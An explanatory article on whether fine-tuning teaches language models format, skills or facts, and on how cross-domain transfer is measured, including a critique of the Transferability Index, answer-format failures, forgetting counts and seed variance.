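# Does fine-tuning teach language models reasoning skills or domain knowledge? The evidence, and how cross-domain transfer is measured

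## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning teaches a skill, a format or a fact?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, work through problems at length, or do better in one field such as medicine. It often works, and often also improves the model on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Researchers disagree about what the model learns. It may learn a tidier way of answering, a method of solving problems or new information. It may also learn nothing new, if training only makes it use an ability it already had.

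### How a language model gets its training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over text gathered mostly from the web and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a model can learn a lot this way. Predicting the "2" in "The square root of 4 is 2" requires some arithmetic, and predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature.

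The number that training pushes down is the token loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a reference text:

Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the text

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Every token counts equally, so in the reference answer "The answer is B", most of the loss comes from the wording rather than the letter.

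A model that has only been pretrained (a "pretrained base") continues text, which may not answer a request. In an example from the post-training chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road". To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the same loss as in pretraining but computes it on answers they want the model to reproduce. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and good responses.

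In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common current form, in which every training prompt has an answer that a program can check. SFT shows the model the whole text of a good answer, while RL of this kind only signals whether the model's own answer was right. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly quantifies the difference. If each attempt yields one bit, a run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems supplies 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. This makes RL of this kind a poor way to teach a model a drug's side effects if it has never seen them before.

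Developers usually run these stages in sequence. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 went through pretraining, two further stages on raw text and SFT on worked reasoning before it split into its two published versions. So "base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under study, and it may already have been fine-tuned extensively. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Users first got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes reasoning models as having absorbed that prompt into their weights.

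Full fine-tuning changes every weight. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the originals stay frozen, and the most common kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + sBA

where W has n rows and m columns, B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and m columns, and s is a scaling factor. The number r is the rank. With a rank of 1, the adapter can measure one feature of the layer's input and add one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to it; with a rank of 8 it has eight such pairs. In GPT-3, where the relevant dimension is 12,288, a full square matrix holds about 151 million numbers and a rank-2 adapter for it about 49,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

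Even low-rank adapters have enough weights to store many facts. Thinking Machines calculated that a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million weights across all its layers.

Some models also split their layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks only a few of them for each token. Routers can choose among adapters too. For example, a method called Arrow sends each token, at every layer, to the adapter that best matches the model's internal state.

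### One medical answer, taken apart

Format is the layout, register, length and template of a response, apart from its content. A skill is a way of solving problems that still works when the subject changes. A fact is information about a domain that nobody could work out from the question alone.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that illustrates a skill, a format and a fact. A 45-year-old mechanic who does not smoke and has no history of asthma becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale and sweating, with contracted pupils and wheezing in all lung fields. What is the best treatment? Suppose the prompt also includes the instructions from *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical test set, to think step by step and finish with a line that gives "Answer:" and a letter. If atropine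 is option B, a good response could read as follows.

| Part of the response | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Let us go through the findings step by step." | Format | It would sit equally well on top of a wrong answer. |
| "One cause should explain the wheeze, the sweating and the small pupils together." | Skill | A mechanic looks for an engine fault in the same way. |
| "Organophosphate pesticides block the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. The excess narrows the pupils, causes sweating and tightens the airways." | Fact | Nothing in the question implies it. |
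| "Asthma would explain the wheeze but not the pupils, and farm machinery can carry pesticide, so poisoning fits better." | Skill, resting on facts | Elimination is general. What asthma does to pupils is not. |
| "Atropine blocks the receptors on which the acetylcholine acts." | Fact | The reader has to know it. |
| "Answer: B" | Format, except for the letter | The template is a convention. The choice of B is the product of the lines above. |

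The fourth row is hard to label, which is typical. Reasoning about medicine uses medical facts at nearly every step, so the labels identify only the main component. Experts also find reasoning and knowledge hard to separate. When Thapa and colleagues asked a medical expert to sort 100 exam questions into the two categories, the expert matched the existing labels on 79% of them. A model given only each question's word count reached 72%. Using a better classifier, the team estimated that only 32.8% of the questions in eleven biomedical benchmarks depend mainly on reasoning, so a model could raise its score a lot through recall.

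A fourth possibility, which the table cannot show, is elicitation, in which training makes the model use an ability it already had. Suppose the base model reaches atropine in 10 of 100 attempts at this question and suggests inhalers in the rest, and after fine-tuning it reaches atropine in 80. It could already produce every line of the good response before fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, contrast elicitation with teaching and warn that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible replies. One training example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants, but it does not teach the model addition.

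Donoway and colleagues propose to distinguish elicitation from teaching by measuring how much information the model learns. They add up the loss on each of the n training examples, measured just before the model trains on it, then subtract n times the finished model's loss on unseen examples. The result, called the excess description length, estimates how much generalizable information the model learned. Elicitation should need very little of it for a large gain, and teaching should need far more. *Bits That Count* reports differences of orders of magnitude in experiments across several model families, and a single example was sometimes enough for elicitation. Format can distort this measure because a model learns a template such as "The answer is X" early and fast, so they recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

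### Two positions

According to the "pretraining view", knowledge and ability come from pretraining, and fine-tuning either selects among things the model can already do or adds general habits, such as answering in the requested form and showing the working. The best-known statement of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis. A more recent, related claim is that adapters hold reusable "cognitive primitives". The view also appears as practical advice in other fields. For example, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model's output and style, with little capacity to add knowledge.

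The best argument that fine-tuning draws on abilities a model already has is how little information adaptation can take. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that would adapt a pretrained model to a task. On a test of grade-school mathematics, their unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so the ability must have been in the weights already. The argument is weaker for facts, because a fact such as "Cisplatin can damage hearing" takes under 30 bytes and a program that small could therefore contain new ones.

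In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning raised a very small model's score at sorting bank customers' queries from 22.2% to 60.5%, while scores on two tests heavy in general knowledge stayed flat at every scale of training. The paper concludes that fine-tuning cannot add world knowledge that the base model lacks. This seems too strong, because the training data did not include those two tests. The flat scores show only that models do not learn facts as a by-product of training on something else.

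The other camp holds the "stored-content view", that fine-tuning also writes domain content into the weights and that its gains are often narrow for that reason. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University, 2025) split medical answers into steps, checked the facts in each step against textbooks, and measured how much each step reduced uncertainty about the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on medical cases raised the factual score from 49.7 to 63.4 but cut the average reduction in uncertainty per step from 0.39 to 0.22, though padding answers with extra steps would be enough to lower that average. Reasoning practice in mathematics and code did not help. After the same SFT, a sister model with heavy prior training in those areas averaged 38.1% on five medical tests, against 52.8% for the model without it.

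But the factual score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model stored new facts. RL on the same cases, without the worked solutions, raised the score by 10.5 points to 60.2, even though a reward of 1 or 0 gives the model no facts about drugs. The researchers attribute this to RL steering the model away from lines of reasoning that contain wrong facts. In their example, the model trained with SFT alone blames carboplatin for a patient's hearing loss, while the model also trained with RL correctly picks cisplatin. If better selection of reasoning can explain that gain, it could also explain much of the 13.7-point gain under SFT.

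Some researchers prefer to use SFT to teach domain knowledge and RL to teach reasoning. *DeReason* (2026) reports that on general science questions RL did worse than SFT on the same problems, even with more data, and attributes this to missing domain knowledge. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses SFT to teach basic domain facts and RL to teach the model to connect them. The model could then answer unseen questions that required chains of four or five links, which its developers interpret as a new ability rather than one the model already had.

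### What each view predicts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medicine and tests it on contract law. The transfer is the change in the law score. On the pretraining view, transfer should be positive as long as the base model's pretraining data included enough law, and largest where the base model handled the task's format poorly. On the stored-content view, transfer should be close to zero, or negative if the medical training displaced something useful.

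Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for one model and tested them on 62 tasks. Several beat the unmodified model, mostly by a relative 1–5%. But when the researchers combined such adapters with a new one trained on the target task, adapters filled with random numbers did about as well as real ones. They found clear transfer only when they built adapters that were highly relevant to the task. This favours the stored-content view, but the base model had already been instruction-tuned, so general habits had little left to contribute.

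The two views differ more in their predictions about new facts. The pretraining view implies that SFT on unfamiliar facts will mostly fail, or will make the model more confident without making it better informed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which forcing knowledge in at this stage made hallucination worse. The stored-content view implies that the model will learn the facts, given enough repetition. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested this with a medical catalogue that pairs each abnormality with an identifier, which is a nearly pure test of factual learning. The results don't fully support either view. The model did learn pairs, but its speed depended heavily on what it had partly encoded in pretraining, and it did worst on terms almost absent from the pretraining text.

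Training on wrong data should be the clearest test of whether a model learns format or content. If it learns mainly format and general habits, worked solutions with false content should help nearly as much as true ones. If it stores content, it should repeat the errors. Something like the first outcome happens in prompting, although prompting changes no weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with incorrect answers can still improve a model's responses. In the extreme case of random labels, Donoway and colleagues show that a model can memorise the labels without getting any better on unseen questions, but their model starts out well calibrated. A model that had not yet learned to reply with a single letter from A to D could learn to do so from random letters, and its score would rise.

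### Why the answer matters

A small, clean set of examples on almost any subject can be enough to teach a model a format. Teaching facts requires examples that cover them. If a domain has 1,000 separate facts and each training example shows one at random, it takes about 7,500 examples on average to show every fact once. For a skill, hard problems with reliable checking are probably a better choice. How far to trust the result also depends on whether the model learned a format, facts or a skill. A medical model whose score rose only because it stopped making formatting errors in its answer line is no safer for patients than before, and one that memorised drug facts may still fail on the patient with the contracted pupils. Elicitation also matters for safety testing, because a dangerous ability that a few examples can bring out is available to anyone who has the weights and those examples,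 even if the model failed every test before fine-tuning.

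## How is transfer between domains measured?

The most direct method is to fine-tune copies of one base model, each on a different domain, and test every copy on every domain. The scores form a matrix with one row for each training domain and one column for each test. This example uses invented scores, in percent correct.

| Training data | Mathematics test | Medicine test | Law test |
|---|---|---|---|
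| None (base model) | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| Medicine | 42 | 65 | 46 |
| Law | 41 | 49 | 55 |

Transfer is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score in the same column. Training on mathematics adds 2 points in medicine and 25 in law. The scores of 60, 65 and 55, where the training and test domains match, measure how well each model learned its own domain.

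Fine-tuning on medicine adds 26 points to the law score, so it is doubtful that the gain from mathematics comes from learning something useful for law. Perhaps the base model knew plenty of law but didn't answer in the form the test required, and any fine-tuning would have fixed that. Only 9 or 10 points of the law model's gain seem to depend on studying law. A researcher who filled in only the mathematics row would probably conclude that mathematics teaches something useful for law. Studies often can't make this comparison because they fill in a single row, since each row requires at least one training run.

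The 25 points are an absolute gain. The relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the base score, which is 125% for law and 4% for medicine. Neither measure is obviously right. A rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 80 to 90 are both gains of 10 points. The first is eight times as large in relative terms, but it removes only a ninth of the errors, while the second removes half.

The base score also affects what kind of change a test can detect. If the base model scores 95 in medicine, training on mathematics can do little except preserve or lower that score. A score of 5 can hardly fall, so the test mainly detects new ability or better use of old ability. At scores in between, gains and losses can cancel out.

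### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a single number for how far gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. They take the relative gain on each benchmark, average these gains within a group of benchmarks, and divide:

Transferability Index = 100 × (mean relative gain on the other benchmarks) / (mean relative gain on the mathematics benchmarks)

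Huan and colleagues calculated a transfer index separately for "other reasoning" and "non-reasoning" benchmarks. A score of 100 means those benchmarks gained as much as mathematics in relative terms, and any score above zero counts as positive transfer. They applied the index to more than 20 models and used it to argue that RL transfers better than SFT.

One of their models shows how the index behaves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on solutions to about 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the solutions with its long-reasoning mode switched off, so they call the fine-tuned model "no-think". Its reported index for other reasoning is +741.5, which would mean the other subjects gained more than seven times as much as mathematics. The scores behind it are as follows.

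| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 16.0 | +0.231 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 13.0 | +0.398 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 60.4 | 77.2 | +0.278 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 22.7 | −0.186 |
| **Mathematics, mean** | | | **+0.180** |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | +0.143 |
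| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | −0.209 |
| ACPBench (planning puzzles) | 10.7 | 69.3 | +5.477 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 35.0 | −0.069 |
| **Other reasoning, mean** | | | **+1.335** |

Dividing 1.335 by 0.180 gives 7.415, so the arithmetic is correct. But nearly all of that result comes from ACPBench, a set of planning puzzles. Without it, the mean relative gain on the other three benchmarks is −0.045 and the index is about −25. The model's transfer therefore changes from very large and positive to mildly negative when ACPBench is left out of the average.

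### Was the base model bad at planning or bad at answering?

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) builds its puzzles from formal descriptions of 13 planning domains. In a sample question from IBM's *ACPBench* repository, a ferry that holds one car is at location l1 with a car on board, and the model must pick the one action that is possible. The right answer is "sail from location l1 to location l0". Every multiple-choice question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25, much better than the base model's 10.7.

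A format failure would explain this well. According to their appendix, Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions and had the model write one answer to each, always choosing its most probable next token. Software then looks for the chosen option in the text. A base model might continue with the words "sail from location l1 to location l0", or invent another puzzle, and get no credit either way. If the model guessed at random whenever it gave a readable letter, it would have to give no readable letter on about 57% of the questions to score 10.7. If its readable answers were better than guesses, that share would have to be higher.

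It's also possible that the base model gave readable letters but systematically chose wrong options. This seems unlikely, because another base model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.3. If its letters had been readable, it would have had to avoid the right answer almost every time, which is about as hard as finding it. All four models that Huan and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base also scored between 64 and 70 on ACPBench despite different training, and the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 64.3 without long reasoning. Most of the 58.6-point rise therefore probably came from the model learning to answer with a letter, although only its raw answers could confirm this. It is also unclear which tasks were scored, because Huan and colleagues describe an average over ten tasks, while IBM lists seven with multiple-choice questions.

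Kokel and colleagues showed how much the prompt alone can change such a score. They gave an 8-billion-parameter base model multiple-choice questions from five of the planning domains. It scored 17.0 when it saw only the question, and 31.4 when the prompt also contained two worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. After they fine-tuned the model on the other eight domains, it scored 70.9 on the same five. The transfer is 53.9 points measured against the first prompt and 39.5 against the second. Even the smaller gain is large, so the model probably learned more than how to answer with a letter. But training and testing used the same seven types of question, so the result shows transfer to new planning domains, not to new kinds of problem.

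### What goes wrong with ratios

The Transferability Index divides by the mathematics gain, which is small here and depends on few questions. Each year's AIME, an American school competition, has 30 questions, so the no-think model's gain of 3.0 points on AIME 2024 amounts to about one more correct answer. If neither AIME score had changed, the mathematics gain would have been 0.023 and the index about 5,800. If the mathematics scores had fallen slightly on average, the index would have been negative, and improvement in other subjects would have counted as negative transfer.

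This makes the index a poor way to rank models. Huan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions with long reasoning. It scored almost as well as the no-think model on ACPBench, better on GPQA, and averaged 49.8 in mathematics, compared with the no-think model's 32.3. Yet its index is about a tenth as large, mainly because it improved more in mathematics.

Base scores near zero cause similar problems. After RL, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.3 to 15.4 on ACPBench, which is a relative gain of about 5,000% even though the final score is still well below chance. The model had also scored 0.0 on both AIME tests before training, so the formula is undefined for those tests. Replacing the no-think model's base score of 10.7 with 25, the score expected from guessing, would cut its index from 741.5 to about 227.

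Averaging relative gains also gives the benchmarks unequal weight, since one point on ACPBench counts for as much as four on GPQA. The two AIME tests make up half of the mathematics average with only 60 questions in total, while MATH500 makes up a quarter with 500. A table showing the absolute gain on every benchmark, alongside the score expected from guessing, would avoid most of these problems and take little more space.

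Answer format can also produce negative measured transfer. The no-think model's index for non-reasoning tasks is −250.2, and the largest contributor is HaluEval, where its score fell from 35.7 to 3.3. HaluEval asks the model to judge whether a text contains a hallucination, so random guessing would score about 50. It is more likely that the scoring software couldn't parse the model's answers than that training on mathematics destroyed its judgement.

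### Counting the questions gained and lost

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. It counts a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer, the usual name for the effect of new training on earlier abilities. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two shares, so it can be zero even when both are large. Harmon and colleagues argue that this cancellation matters most for facts, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

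Multiple-choice tests need a correction, since a lucky guess that later fails looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, then

share of lucky guesses = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The estimate of forgetting by chance is the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it. The estimate of backward transfer by chance is the share of wrong answers before training times the share of lucky guesses after it. These estimates are subtracted from the raw counts, and any negative result is set to zero.

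For example, a model might get 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after fine-tuning, while 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Comparing the two scores would show no change. A random guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky guesses, and the model knew the other 60 answers. Chance forgetting and chance backward transfer are each 10 × 0.30 = 3 questions. Subtracting these leaves 12 answers gained and 12 forgotten, so the model forgot a fifth of the 60 answers it knew.

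The correction is rough. If the model doesn't know the answers to the same 40 questions before and after training and guesses again each time, each of its 10 lucky guesses has a three-in-four chance of failing the second time. Chance alone would turn 7.5 right answers wrong on average, not 3. A model that picks the same letter whenever it is unsure would produce fewer such changes. But Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter count that uses only questions where two runs agree, and the two were highly correlated.

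Correcting for guessing does not correct for problems with answer format. On the no-think model's ACPBench scores, these formulas give a backward transfer of at least 49 points, because they can't distinguish a model that gave no readable answer from one that didn't know the answer. Harmon and colleagues accept this, and note that backward transfer often reflects better elicitation rather than new knowledge. In their study of nearly 30 pairs of models, reasoning training that started from a pretrained base produced large gains in mathematics and logic, and they attribute much of this to better instruction following. When the starting model was already instruction-tuned and the training set was small, they found little backward transfer outside mathematics. This fits the view that a large part of measured transfer comes from learning to answer properly in general, which a model needs to do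 only once.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Using the same prompt to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one can favour whichever model has seen that template in training. When Harmon and colleagues gave base models the chat-style prompt that suits instruction-tuned models, models specialised in code or mathematics appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few examples, which showed the models how to answer. To measure what fine-tuning teaches, it makes more sense to give each model the prompt that suits it best, because otherwise any learning of the format gets counted as transfer.

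Answer extraction can fail even with a good prompt. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that stored the right answer in a variable and then printed it, and others that gave the number listed in an option instead of the option's letter. When the researchers used a second language model to find the intended answer, an outlying model moved closer to the rest, but the overall trends did not change.

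An easier safeguard is to report how often the requested answer line is missing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports this rate for models from three developers, fine-tuned to reason in Greek. After SFT, 24% of the answers lacked the line. Further training with RL cut that share to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards barely changed it. If a report gives only accuracy, readers could mistake such a change for better reasoning.

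### Accuracy or token loss

Loss can show learning that accuracy misses, especially on a small test, because accuracy changes only when an answer changes between wrong and right. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers that of the leading wrong option from 0.60 to 0.50. The loss on the correct option's letter falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but accuracy stays the same because a model that always picks the most probable option still picks the wrong one.

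The average loss on a whole reference answer can mislead because most of it comes from the answer's wording. In a 50-token answer, for example, only the last token, the answer letter, might depend on knowing the subject. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model the style, halving the loss on each of the other 49 tokens from 1.0 to 0.5, but doubles the loss on the letter from 0.7 to 1.4. The average would fall from 0.99 to 0.52 even though the model had become less likely to answer correctly. Splitting the loss by kind of token would reveal this. Loss also penalises correct solutions that are worded differently from the reference, so it is a poor measure for models trained with RL, which rewards a right answer however it is phrased.

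Evaluators can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without asking it to write anything. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this method to check whether their models had lost general ability, and the scores stayed within a few points of the base models'. This avoids having to extract an answer from the model's text, and it would be a good way to test whether Qwen3-14B-Base could already do the planning puzzles. But the model can't reason before answering, so the method would miss a skill that works only through a written chain of thought.

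Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that neither number measures. The base models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded chains of thought. After fine-tuning, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Yet on a 1,000-question Greek test, the best of the 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, compared with 77.2 for the base model. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught a model something even when its accuracy stays flat.

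### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If the fine-tuning data contained the logic test's questions, an apparent transfer from mathematics to logic may just be memory of those questions. Contamination in pretraining is harder to interpret because it can raise the base model's score and leave little room for improvement, or leave memorised answers in the weights that fine-tuning then brings out. A contaminated mathematics test can make transfer look smaller in the Transferability Index, because it inflates the mathematics gain, which is the denominator.

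Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that contamination inflated scores on their translated tests and that standard checks missed it. Checks that look for matching strings of words are of little use once a question is translated.

A common alternative is to test models on newer questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that models trained with RL did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the older test. But the contests vary in difficulty, which weakens this evidence. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) breaks down AIME results by year from 1983 onwards, and most models did unusually badly on the 2025 contest but also on the 1994 contest, which had been public for decades. A fairer check is to compare the trained model's gain over its base model on the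 two tests, since a harder contest lowers both models' scores.

### How many runs are enough?

Reasoning models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test depending on the random seed, the number that fixes these choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds on small tests. They recommend averaging at least 10 runs. When they re-tested several small models that other teams had trained with RL, the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the starting model's own variation across seeds.

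Averaging over several attempts doesn't remove the problem on a test of 30 questions. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one small model's AIME 2024 score ranged from 42.9 to 47.5 across three seeds, even though each score was an average over eight attempts per question. The same model's average over four contests varied by only 1.3 points. The no-think model's 3.0-point gain on AIME 2024, which is part of the denominator of the index, is smaller than the 4.6-point range across seeds on that contest.

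Evaluation settings unrelated to training also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found differences of up to 15 points from changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and up to 8 points from running the same model on different hardware. A transfer score that compares a new result with a base score copied from another paper includes any differences caused by these settings.

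The training seed sets the order of the examples and the adapter's starting weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same adapter three times, changing only this seed, and tested it without randomness in the answers. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give the requested answer line in 41% of cases, against 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the variation may come from formatting rather than ability. In another case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. With only one training run, researchers could easily have reported this as a loss of logical reasoning.

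## How much of instruction tuning is learning a format?

The best-known answer is that instruction tuning is almost entirely learning a format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a version of the pretraining view in which alignment (instruction tuning and the RL that often follows it) teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

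To test this, they built LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Three quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems, and judged them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

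This shows that 1,000 examples can produce answers people like. It is weaker evidence about ability, because many of the prompts asked for things like advice or a travel plan, where presentation matters a lot. The hypothesis also combines two claims, that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches only a format. The first could be true and the second false, because a model might get all its abilities from pretraining and still need fine-tuning to learn when to use them.

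### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a chat model with its pretrained base token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose ranks differed most were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or the openings of refusals. The differences were largest at the start of an answer.

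Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. Their conclusion is convincing for facts but weaker for reasoning, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had started. Once an answer begins "To find the total cost, multiply", the chat model has already done most of the planning. The count also gives every token equal weight, as token loss does.

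Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same effect with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing general instructions and three examples in a polished assistant style. GPT models graded the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version, while Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. A prompt changes no weights, so the base models must already have been able to handle most of these requests. But Lin and colleagues accept that mathematics and programming may still require fine-tuning.

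### Learning the list of allowed answers

The role of format is easier to measure on tasks with a right answer. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on a large collection of tasks, each with a written definition and examples, and tested it on unseen tasks. Scores hardly changed in a version where they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of the allowed labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks.

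In another version, the example in each prompt paired an input with a wrong output of the right form. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong examples made almost no difference, and with 200, correct examples were slightly better. The model was still trained to produce correct answers, so this is a milder test than training on wrong worked solutions.

Random guessing among the allowed labels would account for much of the gain. Before tuning, the model scored 12.8% on the classification tasks and gave an allowed label only 27% of the time. Training on one item per task raised its score to 43% and its rate of allowed labels to 97%. But choosing an allowed label at random scores 42.6%, so at that point the model had learned little of use beyond the list of labels. With 200 items per task, it scored 52%.

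Evaluators can remove this effect by restricting a model's answers to the allowed labels. When Kung and Peng did this for T0, another instruction-tuned model, its score rose from 34.0% to 51.3% with no further training. Its original score was lower than guessing would give because more than a third of its answers were not valid labels.

Larger models scored higher. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 4.4% to 59.2% with full definitions and to 56.6% with reduced ones. Both scores are well above guessing, so learning the format can't fully explain them, although the remaining ability may have come from pretraining. Alpaca 7B, which had been trained on a broad range of requests, did use the definitions. Reducing them at test time lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

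### Following instructions after training on none

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on the answers from the LIMA data and left the questions blank. A language model then judged this answer-only model's responses to new requests against those of a model tuned on the full question-and-answer pairs. The answer-only model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%.

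The base model could apparently match answers to questions. It assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to some other question in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. But it rated other kinds of text, such as another question, as more likely than any answer.

Training on a single narrow task also helped. A model trained only on solutions to mathematics word problems won 23.7% of the comparisons, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%, even though the test included requests for things like recipes. Training on chess games didn't help (2.1%). Hewitt and colleagues then wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model's probabilities. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer got longer, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The base model with these rules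 won 24.4%, about as much as the models trained on mathematics or poetry.

Three rules like these can't contain knowledge of cooking or history. So when fine-tuning a pretrained model on mathematics improves its answers about history, much of the gain may come from changes this simple. Such changes don't account for the full effect of instruction tuning, since models that win a quarter of their comparisons with the instruction-tuned model are still clearly worse than it.

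### More data keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these tests measured style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each curve. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. The scores did not level off after a few hundred examples, although this growth can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

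They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on the LIMA data and one on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. This is good evidence that preference tests can miss a large difference in ability. Some of the 32-point gap may still be format, because only the GSM8K version was trained on the layout of GSM8K solutions.

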